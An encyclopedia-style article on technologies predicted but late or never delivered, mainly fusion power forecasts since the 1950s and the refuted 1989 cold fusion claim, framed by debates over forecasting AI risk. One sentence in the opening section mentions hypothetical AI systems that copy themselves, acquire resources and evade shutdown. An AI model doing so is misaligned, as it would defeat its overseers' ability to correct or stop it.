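# Heralded technologies that failed to arrive when predicted

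## What counts as a predicted technology that failed to arrive

A heralded technology is one that prominent experts, firms or governments publicly predicted would arrive, and would matter, by a stated or implied date. Fusion power plants, flying cars and machines that think like people were all heralded in the twentieth century. Some heralded technologies have never arrived. Others arrived decades late, or arrived on time but changed much less than their promoters had predicted. A few were based on claims that were false from the start.

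People now argue about how far this history applies to artificial intelligence, particularly transformative AI, which would change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments) estimated the chances of various threats to humanity. The specialists were more worried, above all about AI. Despite incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

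Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was himself worried about AI, offered a partial explanation, which Scott Alexander quoted on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2023. McCluskey wrote that many of the other superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was a repeat of the hype behind earlier disappointments, and that they remembered technologies such as the internet adding less to economic growth than predicted. This is one participant's account of people he disagreed with, but a follow-up project found much the same thing. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week debate in spring 2023 between eleven people who were skeptical of AI risk and eleven who were concerned about it. The skeptics argued that past change had been slow, that new tools take a long time to spread, and that old ones persist because users are more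 attached to them than people expect. The concerned side replied that AI would change the world so radically that past frequencies were a poor guide, and one participant said such frequencies help little if AI brings growth of 15 percent a year.

The two sides disagree about whether AI will bring such growth, so that reply assumes much of what it needs to establish. The skeptics have a similar problem, since they assume that AI belongs with the technologies that disappointed. Both sides seem to have known this. The concerned participants granted that people had often predicted huge changes from technologies that turned out to be fairly unimportant, and the skeptics granted that major changes sometimes happen quickly. They still finished far apart. The concerned participants' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was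 0.12 percent.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes of this sort are mostly about the history of technological change and only secondarily about AI systems. They call the two camps "transformationalists" and "skeptics". One transformationalist, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, argues that each technology grows fast and then levels off, but new ones keep taking over from the old, so progress as a whole stays exponential. If he is right, even a long list of stalled technologies would be little evidence about the overall trend. It would still be relevant to forecasts that a particular technology will arrive by a particular date, and most claims about AI are forecasts of this kind.

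Fisher and Severini are probably right about much of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues searched for questions resolving by 2030 that might bring the camps closer together, and one of the best would close only about 5 percent of the gap. But facts about AI systems matter too, since the median skeptic expected to raise the estimate tenfold, to 1 percent, if evaluators found systems that could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

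### Four outcomes

"Failed to arrive" is a loose phrase, and it covers four different outcomes.

A technology cannot be early or late if the claim that it existed was false. In 1989 two chemists in Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a table-top cell. Other laboratories tried and failed to repeat the result.

Some predicted technologies have still not arrived. Physicists have worked since the 1950s on power stations that would fuse very hot hydrogen. The physics is sound (fusion powers the sun), but no fusion plant sells electricity. One may still do so, so any verdict on fusion power is provisional, but the forecasts whose dates have passed were wrong.

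Some predicted technologies arrived decades late. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), an essay arguing against short AI timelines, lists self-driving cars twice among the field's failed predictions, for 1958 and for 2016. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, about sixty years after the earlier forecast.

Sometimes a technology arrived on time but did not bring the changes its promoters had predicted. Nuclear stations were supplying electricity to national grids by the late 1950s, roughly as promised, but the almost free electricity that some of their champions expected did not follow. McCluskey's skeptics would include the internet as well, though that is more contestable, since whether it disappointed depends on whose prediction one checks and over which years. One participant in the follow-up project recalled that growth ran above 4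 percent a year during the internet boom of 1997 to 2000, and took this as a possible precedent for fast growth in the AI era.

### Three questions about one forecast

A forecast about a technology usually combines three claims: that the technology will work, that it will work by a certain date, and that it will have a certain effect. Each claim can be right or wrong separately.

| Technology | Did it work? | When? | With what effect? |
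|---|---|---|---|
| Room-temperature fusion | No | Never | None |
| Fusion power plants | Not yet as a power source | Later than the early forecasts | None so far on electricity supply |
| Driverless cars | Yes, in some cities | Decades after the 1958 forecast | Small so far: most people still drive themselves |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Roughly on time | Electricity did not become almost free |

There are three different answers to whether the driverless car failed to arrive when predicted, and a writer can truthfully cite it as a prediction that came true or as one that failed.

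The same separation clears up some of the argument over AI. In the project by Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptics and the concerned group largely agreed that someone would develop AI by 2100 that outperforms people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The skeptics' median probability was 90 percent and the concerned group's was 88 percent. They differed much more on when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. A skeptic in this sense may still expect powerful AI, so historical cases of technologies that arrived late or had little effect are much closer to the skeptic's position than cases of technologies that never worked, which are weak evidence for it.

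### The vocabulary of scoring

A dated forecast is a prediction specific enough about what will happen and when that someone can mark it right or wrong. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, collected old predictions, including a checkable 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, and a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, which can't be checked because nobody wrote down how accurate a reliable forecast must be. A forecast can also give a precise year and still be too vague to check. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling rate of coal extraction, predicted that the rate of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That year has passed, and it is still hard to say what would have made his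 prediction correct.

A status-quo forecast is a prediction that a new technology will not arrive, or will change little, within a given period. It can be wrong like any other forecast, though people often treat it as mere caution. Researchers can also turn it into a mechanical rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual participants failed to beat a "no-change" algorithm on the 38 tournament questions that had come due, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

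A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which the predicted thing happened, and the reference class is the set of past cases chosen as comparable. The Astral Codex Ten essay gives an example from the tournament, which defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Centuries of records on natural plagues suggest a base rate of about 25 percent per century, or 20 percent for the years to 2100. Medicine is better now than it was for most of those centuries, so forecasters should give a lower estimate. The experts estimated 8 percent and the superforecasters 4 percent. The two groups' estimates were fairly close where there was clear past data, but differed more for events that had never happened.

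With AI, the difficulty is choosing the reference class. Different participants in the project of Rosenberg and colleagues proposed the industrial revolution, the growth effects of earlier technologies, past scares such as the Y2K computer bug, and the extinction of other species after humans arrived. These give very different starting probabilities, and the arithmetic of base rates doesn't determine which class to use. Forecasters call reasoning from a reference class the outside view, and reasoning from a model of how the particular thing works the inside view. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites one well-known AI forecast of each type. Ajeya Cotra's from 2020 rests on an explicit model of how AI may develop, and Tom Davidson's from 2021 uses reference classes.

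Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of forecasts that come true. Muehlhauser points out that if half of a person's predictions come true, their calibration is excellent if they claimed 50 percent confidence and terrible if they claimed 90 percent. Without a stated confidence, nobody can judge their calibration. Good calibration alone does not prove insight, since anyone can be perfectly calibrated about coin flips.

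The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives a 90 percent chance to each of two technologies, of which one arrives on time and one does not:

- Arrived: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- Did not arrive: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

The average is 0.41. A forecaster who said 50 percent both times would have scored 0.25, so the penalty for confident error is heavy. A forecaster can also get a low score without knowing anything about the technologies. If only one of twenty heralded technologies arrives within the period, giving every one a probability of zero scores 0.05, which looks excellent but misses the only one that arrived. A Brier score therefore means little without knowing how hard the questions were and what a simple rule would have scored on them.

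### What each kind of evidence can establish

A detailed history of one technology can show who promised what, which obstacle stopped the work, and whether anyone could have seen the obstacle at the time. It can't show how often such failures happen, because cases are selected, usually for being interesting. Comparing several technologies helps separate recurring causes, such as cost or regulation, from accidents of a single story. These comparisons don't show how often failures happen either, and they are weaker still if they leave out technologies that faced the same obstacles and succeeded.

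Estimating how often forecasts come true requires a large collection of them, chosen by a rule that ignores how they turned out and then scored. The share that came true is a base rate for forecasts of that kind, from that period and those sources. Such collections exist, but vague wording and missing probabilities limit what anyone can conclude from them.

Surveys record what a group believes on a given date, and their accuracy can be judged only once the predicted dates arrive. In tournaments, many people put probabilities on the same questions, so organisers can compare their scores directly. But most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the source of much of what researchers know about superforecasters, ran for one to six months, according to Muehlhauser. Skill at such short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range forecasts of technology, and Rosenberg and colleagues concede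 that no evidence exists that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades.

### Selection by fame, and hindsight

Muehlhauser found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes. People who think it feasible list a few old predictions that look prescient, while those who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly, and examples of both are easy to find. Arthur C. Clarke's essay *Hazards of Prophecy* examines experts who wrongly called new technologies impossible. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* accepts those cases but counters them with AI predictions that failed because the forecasters were too optimistic.

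The lists mislead because writers tend to fill them with famous predictions. A promise becomes famous when a prominent person makes it, the public wants what was promised, and the result is embarrassing. Suppose, for illustration, that half of 1,000 technology forecasts came true, and that later writers remember one failure in ten but only one success in fifty. They will remember 50 failures and 10 successes, and will conclude that five forecasts in six fail. The bias can also run the other way, because people remember the skeptics who declared flight or spaceflight impossible but not the many who correctly doubted inventions that are now forgotten.

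People tend to forget successful predictions because they stop looking like forecasts. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1964 prediction that a central data storage facility with wide access, for general or specialised information retrieval, would be in use between 1971 and 1991. A reader today hardly notices that this was a prediction, because it sounds like a clumsy description of going online. It is also too vague to score, since the date it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. A personal helicopter in every garage still looks like a forecast because nobody has one.

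Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it, makes all this worse. When a technology stalls, the obstacle that stopped it looks obvious in retrospect, and its promoters look foolish or dishonest. People who doubted a technology that succeeded also look foolish, even if they had reasonable grounds at the time. The remedy is to read what people wrote before the outcome was known, including any probabilities they gave. Most of the twentieth century's famous technology forecasts included no probabilities, so a historian can recover what was promised but not how sure the forecaster was.

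## Controlled fusion power since the 1950s

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Forecasts of when it would supply electricity are nearly as old as the research. Most projects use two heavy forms of hydrogen as fuel. Deuterium is plentiful in seawater, but tritium is extremely rare in nature, so operators would have to make it from lithium.

### What a fusion reactor has to achieve

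Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed, which requires very hot fuel. At such temperatures the fuel becomes a plasma, a gas of loose electrons and nuclei. No ordinary container can hold it, because a plasma cools and picks up impurities when it touches a solid wall.

In 1955 the British engineer J. D. Lawson worked out what a useful reactor would need. As Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain, he started by comparing how fast a plasma heats itself with how fast it radiates energy away. When deuterium and tritium fuse, a neutron carries off about four fifths of the energy and leaves the plasma. A charged helium nucleus keeps the other fifth and can heat the fuel around it. The plasma can therefore keep itself hot only if

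¼ f n² ⟨σv⟩ ε ≥ C n² √T

The left side is the self-heating per unit volume, where n is the density of nuclei, ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily they react at temperature T, ε is the energy from one reaction, and f is the fraction of that energy that stays in the fuel, one fifth. The right side is the energy lost as radiation, where C is a constant. Density is squared on both sides and cancels, so the fuel has to reach about 4.3 keV, or roughly 50 million degrees Celsius, whatever its density.

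That calculation assumes perfect insulation. Real plasmas also leak heat, and the energy confinement time, τ, measures how well they retain it. Density matters once heat leaks, because denser fuel reacts faster and can make up for a shorter confinement time. Physicists often track the product of density, temperature and confinement time, n × T × τ, which they call the triple product. Magnetic machines hold a plasma about a millionth as dense as air for comparatively long periods. Laser machines compress a pellet of fuel to enormous density, and it burns for about 90 trillionths of a second.

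The triple product is convenient but can mislead. In *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025), Wurzel and Hsu warn that density and confinement time can substitute for each other, but temperature cannot substitute for either. The American experiment MagLIF reached a triple product that would be enough to break even at about 20 keV, but its fuel was at a temperature of only 2.6 keV. TFTR, at Princeton, still holds the triple-product record for its type of machine because its plasma was exceptionally hot, but JET, in Europe, produced more energy for each unit put in.

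Scientific gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel, and Q = 1 is scientific breakeven. Q leaves out the electricity lost in running the lasers or heaters, and it counts heat as output although a power station sells electricity. Wall-plug gain divides the fusion energy by the electricity drawn from the grid, and engineering gain divides the electricity a plant exports by the electricity it uses to run itself. Lawson's threshold for a useful reactor was a gain of 2. Wurzel and Hsu think practical power will probably require a scientific gain of at least 20 with magnets and at least 100 with lasers.

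### The forecasts and the joke about them

The earliest famous announcement of controlled fusion was false. On 24 March 1951 President Juan Perón said that Argentina had "completed thermonuclear reactions under conditions of control". According to Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, Perón expected the device to end the country's energy shortages and predicted that energy would be sold in bottles. He cancelled the programme a year later, after its results proved fraudulent. Like the room-temperature fusion claim of 1989, the announcement described something that had not happened, and it is little evidence of how hard real fusion would be.

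In 1958, the team behind Britain's ZETA project announced that its machine had achieved fusion, and the director, Sir John Cockcroft, said he was 90 percent certain. The claim was an honest mistake, and the team later retracted it. Cockcroft was unusual for the period in putting a number on his confidence, though one wrong claim at 90 percent confidence doesn't show that he was badly calibrated.

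The clearest dated forecast came ten years later from David J. Rose. *Science News* reported on 17 February 1968 that, in his view, "full-scale development could begin within five years", and that it might take "20 to 30 years beyond that" for fusion to reach the power grid. *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, by Temming, reprints the passage. If development had begun in 1973, the forecast would put fusion on the grid between 1993 and 2003. Both dates have passed without a fusion plant. The words "could" and "might" make the forecast more tentative than later retellings suggest. The heading, "Power within 30 years", makes it sound firmer than the text, which allows up to 35.

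The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed in 1980, made it a national goal of the United States to operate a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". This was a goal rather than a forecast, but legislators presumably thought it was achievable. Lockheed Martin set a much bolder schedule in 2014, when it said it would build a compact test reactor within a year, a prototype within five years and an operational device within five more, by 2024. Critics complained that the company offered no data, and by 2017 the project had got little further than a plasma-confinement experiment.

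A long-standing joke in the field is that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. Popik, in *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, cites a 1990 example in which the physicist Robert L. Park quoted the joke to *BusinessWeek* and added that the wait now seemed to be sixty years. Turchi (2022) offers a variation in *Fusion power's future*. In the briefings he remembers from his sixty years in plasma physics, the reactor was ten years away when the programmes were ten years old, twenty years away when they were twenty, and so on.

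The dated forecasts fit neither version very well. Rose's outer limit was 35 years away in 1968, and the target in the 1980 act was about 20 years away. In 2018, Temming gave 2040, then 22 years away, as the earliest optimistic date for a plant on the grid. These forecasts come from different people and concern different milestones, so they are not a proper series, but they suggest that the joke exaggerates how uniform the forecasts were. Each one whose date has passed was too early. Turchi adds that people used to tell the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

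### What the machines achieved

Most magnetic fusion research uses the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields keep the plasma off the walls. Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm devised it in the Soviet Union in 1951, and the first one ran in 1958. By the 1990s large tokamaks were producing substantial fusion power for short periods. TFTR reached 10.7 megawatts in 1994. JET, in England, produced 16 megawatts in 1997, about two thirds of the 24 megawatts used to heat the plasma.

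Fumento describes reports from that decade that Japan's JT-60 tokamak was producing five watts for every four it consumed, but the machine used only deuterium. The figure was a calculation of what it would have produced with the more reactive mixture of deuterium and tritium.

| Machine | Date | Fusion output | Scientific gain (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JET | 1997 | 16 MW | 0.67 |
| JET | 2021 | 59 MJ | 0.33 |
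| JET | 2023 | 69 MJ | 0.37 |
| National Ignition Facility | December 2022 | 3.1 MJ | 1.5 |
| National Ignition Facility | April 2025 | 8.6 MJ | 4.13 |
| ITER (goal) | Not before 2039 | 500 MW | 10 |

In JET's later experiments, which had lower gain, Wurzel and Hsu point out that the operators were trying to sustain long pulses and prepare for a bigger machine. While those experiments set records for total energy released, no tokamak has beaten JET's 1997 gain. ITER, a joint project of the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea, should have done so by now, but it is still under construction in southern France.

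Laser fusion passed breakeven first, after a long period in which it seemed unlikely to. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams at a tiny target, and the resulting X-rays crush a capsule of fuel. Its planners originally scheduled it to open in 2003 and aimed for ignition in 2010, later changed to 2012. A shot usually counts as ignition if it releases more fusion energy than the lasers deliver. In 2013 NIF's best result was 14 kilojoules from 1.8 megajoules of laser light, a gain of less than 0.01. In a 2016 review, the US Department of Energy said the question was now whether, rather than when, NIF would reach ignition in its current configuration.

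The National Ignition Facility (NIF) reached ignition on 5 December 2022, twelve years after its promoters' original target, with a yield more than 200 times that of the 2013 result. Skeptics who had predicted that NIF would not achieve ignition were also wrong. Stephen Bodner, a physicist who had worked on fusion at Livermore, made that prediction in a 1995 paper, and it still appeared correct in 2012 and 2016.

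Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that yields then rose to 5.2 megajoules in February 2024 and 8.6 megajoules on 7 April 2025, and attributes the later improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser energy. A Russian news report from November 2026, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), still gives 8.6 megajoules as the record. It also describes a new capsule design that blurs the sharp edges of the tungsten layer in the carbon shell. This seems to stop shell material from mixing into the fuel, and neutron output rose to as much as 2.2 times that of the closest comparable shot with the old design.

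### From laser energy to the wall plug

News coverage of the December 2022 shot often said that scientists had got more energy out than they put in. That is true only of the energy in the laser beams. Kritcher (2023), in *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*, gives the electricity needed as 300 to 400 megajoules, and Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* puts the energy that reached the fuel capsule itself at about 250 kilojoules. So the same 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy can give three very different ratios:

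- Energy reaching the capsule: 3.1 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 12
- Laser energy reaching the target: 3.1 ÷ 2.05 ≈ 1.5
- Electricity from the grid: 3.1 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.01

The April 2025 record raises the last figure to about 0.03, if the lasers drew the same 300 megajoules. That overstates the result, because the output is heat. If a power station turned 40 percent of the heat into electricity, the record shot would return about 3.4 of the 300 megajoules, or a little over 1 percent.

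NIF's lasers turn about 0.7 percent of their electricity into light on the target. Under the same assumptions, a plant built around them would need a gain of about 360 just to power itself, and NIF's best result is 4.13. Newer lasers are much more efficient, according to Physics World. With a 10 percent efficient laser, a plant would break even at a gain of 25, and at a gain of 100 it would make four times the electricity its laser used. This is roughly where the estimate of 100 for practical laser fusion comes from.

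A power station would also have to fire much more often. NIF, whose main job is research on nuclear weapons, manages about one shot a day. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, said that a commercial reactor would need a few every minute, according to the American Physical Society. Scientific breakeven was therefore a much earlier milestone on the way to electricity than the word "breakeven" suggests.

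The gap also exists for magnetic machines, though it is smaller. ITER's goal is 500 megawatts of fusion heat from 50 megawatts of heating, a scientific gain of 10. World Nuclear News' *ITER delays revision of project's timeline* says that running the plant may take about 300 megawatts of electricity. ITER is not designed to generate electricity, but converting 500 megawatts of heat at 40 percent efficiency would give 200 megawatts, so a machine with this gain could still use more power than it produced.

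### The underfunding defence

Fusion researchers usually reply to the list of missed dates that the dates depended on money governments never provided. This reply has some merit, because American planners in the 1970s did tie their dates to budgets, predicting a working plant sooner if annual spending was higher. If the money for such a schedule never comes, the forecast has not been tested and can't be called right or wrong.

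However, the defence covers fewer of the forecasts than its supporters imply. Rose's 1968 prediction, as reprinted in *Science News*, includes no condition about funding. The politicians who set the goal of 1980 also controlled the budget. A forecast that the state will deliver a technology by some date is partly a forecast of what the state will pay. A physicist who assumed generous funding and didn't get it may have been right about the physics, but the date would still have misled anyone who relied on it.

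The schedules that assumed generous funding were probably also unrealistic. It is impossible to know what a bigger budget would have achieved in the 1970s, but NIF and ITER received very large sums and were still late. NIF's cost rose from a projected $1 billion to at least $4 billion, and its delay in reaching ignition was mostly due to physics problems. The machine was built and its lasers worked by the original target date, but the capsules did not implode as well as expected, and researchers took another decade to improve them.

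ITER has also been delayed repeatedly. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay* gives a timeline in which the date for first plasma moves from 2016 to 2019, then 2020, then 2025. In 2024 the project replaced that milestone with the start of research operations, planned for 2034. The expected start was nine years away in 2016 and ten years away in 2024. The estimated cost was about €15 billion in 2010, and the 2024 plan added another €5 billion. Large one-off projects outside fusion often overrun too. Becoulet, in slides for ITER, lists late deliveries, quality problems, trouble with the regulator, Covid and "unrealistic plans" as causes, but not a shortage of money.

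The argument in Turchi's letter is probably a better defence. Engineers improved electric rocket engines by building and testing many of them in quick succession. A large fusion machine costs billions and takes decades, so researchers get few attempts and learn slowly from each. More money in the 1970s and 1980s might have paid for more machines at once, allowing researchers to learn faster. That could have brought fusion forward by years, although nobody has a good way to estimate how many.

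Weak demand may have kept budgets low. The Soviet fusion leader Lev Artsimovich said in 1972 that fusion would be ready when society needed it, and Fumento argues that society has mostly not needed it, since other fuels were available and few people worried about running out. If Fumento is right, a forecaster in 1968 could have seen that possibility without knowing any plasma physics.

### Where the dates stand in late 2026

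ITER is now keeping to the schedule it adopted in 2024. Workers installed the sixth of the nine modules that form its core almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They lowered the seventh into place on 25 and 26 November, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) says the last two are due in the first half of 2027. This is a real improvement, but a modest one, because the schedule was reset only two years ago. The hardest parts are still to come. The plan is to reach full magnetic energy in 2036 and to start using deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039. The previous plan had scheduled the use of that fuel for 2035, and an earlier one for 2023.

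ITER did not produce its first plasma in 2025, as scheduled. Its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, told Science|Business that the cancelled test was "really rather symbolic", and that the machine will be more complete when it starts. He has a point, since the 2034 milestone is more demanding than the one it replaced, and fusion experiments proper are delayed by four years rather than nine. But his argument is less persuasive because the project did not call first plasma symbolic while it was still on the schedule.

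Private companies have made more aggressive promises. Helion, based in Washington state, originally said that its Polaris prototype could demonstrate net electricity, meaning more electricity than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. In April 2026, the Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?* reported that no fusion device had done this. Helion's latest prototype had reached 150 million degrees, and the company says it needs 250 to 300 million for commercial operation. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company had also changed the goal for Polaris to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only converting some fusion energy into electricity. Helion said that "net electricity" had no clear definition in the industry, although Neuhauser notes that the term is in common use.

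Helion's other promise is still open. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft from a plant that would be online by 2028 and produce at least 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up, as TRT World's *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion* reported. During 2026 the company removed from its website the prediction that the plant would produce electricity by 2028. The site now says that "initial operations" will begin in 2028, without defining them. An executive also said publicly that the plant would reach full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. That statement got attention, but the removal of the electricity prediction matters more, because the original ramp-up period already allowed full power to slip into 2029.

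Some physicists also doubt whether Helion's design can work at all. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas, who describes himself as a pessimist about fusion companies in general, calculated that a machine like Polaris would probably not release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. The German physicist Karl Lackner questioned the assumption that the nuclei in a power plant could stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion replies that its system recovers electrical energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and that it can finish the reaction before the nuclei cool. Measurements from Polaris would do more to settle the argument than further papers.

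Commonwealth Fusion Systems, in Massachusetts, has a more conventional design and later dates. It is building SPARC, a compact tokamak with unusually strong superconducting magnets, and has raised $4 billion, about 30 percent of all capital the fusion industry has attracted. Early in 2026 its marketing chief, Joe Paluska, said that fusion was "actually two years away", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026). He meant that the company would switch on SPARC in 2027. SPARC should release more fusion energy than it takes to heat the plasma, but it is a demonstration machine that will not supply a grid, unlike the power stations the old joke was about.

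The company's power station, ARC, is due later. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) says ARC will turn 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power into 400 megawatts of net electricity. In June its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said ARC would reach the grid in the early 2030s, but by the end of July he was saying "in the 2030s". Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* also quotes him as saying that SPARC was about 80 percent complete and that he had no update on its completion date. The change of wording may not mean that ARC's schedule has slipped, and neither date has passed.

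## The 1989 cold fusion claim and how experiments refuted it

On 23 March 1989, Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton and Stanley Pons of the University of Utah claimed at a press conference in Utah that they had produced fusion at room temperature. Other laboratories could start checking the claim the next day because the experiment needed only a jar, two electrodes and a source of current, whereas nobody can check the promises about SPARC and ARC until the machines run. Within six weeks, most physicists who had followed the matter thought the claim was wrong.

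### The cell and the claim

Fleischmann and Pons (1989), in *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, described a cell with a palladium rod as the negative electrode and platinum as the positive one. Both stood in heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. An electric current splits the heavy water, forming oxygen at the platinum and deuterium at the palladium, which can absorb large quantities of it. The two chemists thought that deuterium nuclei crowded into the metal might come close enough to fuse. They kept the cell in a water bath and calculated its heat output from the temperature difference between the cell and the bath.

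Fleischmann and Pons reported that nine cells gave off between 5 and 111 percent more heat than the current could account for. Pons told reporters that one wire had produced 26 watts per cubic centimetre, about four and a half times the input. In its press release, the university predicted that the discovery would be "relatively easy to make into a usable technology". It gave no date, but this prediction made the announcement front-page news.

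At the same time, Steven Jones at nearby Brigham Young University reported that similar cells produced a few neutrons but no measurable heat. Nature (1989) gave his total as 170 ± 23 counts. Even if Jones was right, his result had no bearing on energy supply.

### Why there should have been neutrons

Physics Today (1989) pointed out that heat alone does not prove fusion. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they nearly always do one of two things, about equally often:

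- D + D → helium-3 + neutron, releasing 3.27 MeV
- D + D → tritium + proton, releasing 4.03 MeV

A third reaction, which makes helium-4 and a gamma ray, is about ten million times rarer. Each fusion releases an average of 3.65 MeV, or about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so one watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion reactions per second. Half of these reactions should produce a neutron, and neutrons pass easily out of a glass cell. Fleischmann and Pons claimed to have detected neutrons, but a billion times fewer than the heat they reported would require.

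Defenders suggested that fusion inside a metal might follow different rules and produce almost only tritium. *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the Energy Research Advisory Board's review for the US Department of Energy, answered that newly formed tritium nuclei move fast enough to fuse with the deuterium around them, which would still release about 100 million neutrons per second for each watt. Others suggested that the reaction made helium-4 and passed all its energy to the metal as heat. Helium should then have built up in the electrodes, but nobody found any.

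There was also no reason to expect palladium to help deuterium nuclei fuse. The nuclei are farther apart in the metal (at least 0.17 nanometres) than in ordinary deuterium gas (0.074 nanometres). Even in the gas, fusion is so rare that, by the panel's calculation, a quantity with the mass of the sun would produce one fusion a year.

### From March to November

Two postdocs at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) began a test on 24 March, after reading about the announcement in a newspaper. According to Caltech, the effort started "as a lark" and grew to involve about 20 people. Most groups had to work from press reports at first, because the Utah paper did not appear until 10 April.

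The earliest replications seemed to support the claim. Around 10 April, one group at Texas A&M University announced excess heat of 20 to 80 percent, and the Georgia Institute of Technology announced that it had detected neutrons. Georgia Tech withdrew its result on 13 April because its detectors had responded to heat, and the Texas group withdrew its result in June. Physicists at Frascati, in Italy, reported neutrons from titanium in deuterium gas but could not confirm them later. Robert Huggins of Stanford University also reported excess heat. His result was more persuasive than most because he had compared heavy water with ordinary water.

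Negative results took longer because careful groups had to calibrate their instruments and run controls. A control cell might use ordinary water, or platinum instead of palladium, because platinum does not absorb deuterium in the same way. If the "excess heat" also appears in the control, it is an error.

| Laboratory | Heavy-water cells | Controls | Excess heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah (Fleischmann and Pons) | 9 | None | 5–111% |
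| Texas A&M (Bockris) | 10 | Platinum | 5–25%, in 3 cells |
| Minnesota | 3 | Ordinary water | 2–21%, in 2 cells |
| Caltech | 5 | Ordinary water | None |
| MIT | 1 of a matched pair | Ordinary water | None |
| Harwell, England | 11 | 14 cells | None |

*Searches for low-temperature nuclear fusion of deuterium in palladium* (1989), by Nathan Lewis and colleagues at Caltech, reported experiments with several palladium pretreatments and electrolytes. The team found no excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium or helium. Its limit on neutrons was a fifth of the rate Jones had reported, which was already about a trillion times too low to explain a watt of heat. Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues ran two matched cells at MIT for ten days and described the test in *Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma-Ray Emission Rates, Other Fusion Products* (1990). The British nuclear laboratory at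 Harwell ran some of its cells for up to 33 days, which made it harder to argue that its researchers had stopped too soon.

Lewis presented the Caltech results to the American Physical Society in Baltimore on 1 May, 39 days after the press conference. Eight of the nine leading speakers said they considered the Utah claim dead, and the ninth abstained. The chemists were less sure, and at a meeting of the Electrochemical Society a week later, several groups reported confirming the excess heat.

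In July, the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research* reported the Energy Department panel's draft conclusion that the evidence was not persuasive and did not justify a special programme. In its final report in November, the panel reached the same conclusion, but it supported modest funding for well-designed experiments and conceded that nobody could yet disprove every claim. Supporters of cold fusion could fairly object that the panel was not neutral, because one member, Mark Wrighton, had worked on the MIT experiment and another, Steven Koonin, had publicly blamed the Utah result on "incompetence and delusion".

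In the panel's lists of published and unpublished heat measurements, 16 groups reported excess heat or bursts of it and 26 reported none. The quality of the measurements and the missing fusion products were much better reasons to reject the claim than this count, which would not have settled the question.

### What was wrong with the measurements

Most of the cells were open, so the deuterium and oxygen escaped and took energy with them. Experimenters allowed for this by subtracting 1.527 volts times the current from the electrical input power. That is correct only if none of the gas recombines into heavy water inside the cell. A cell running at 5 volts and 1 ampere has an input of 5 watts. If a fifth of the gas recombines, the cell gives off 0.3 watts that the experimenter believes has left with the gas, which looks like 6 percent excess heat. Some groups had left bare platinum or palladium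 above the liquid, where it would speed up recombination.

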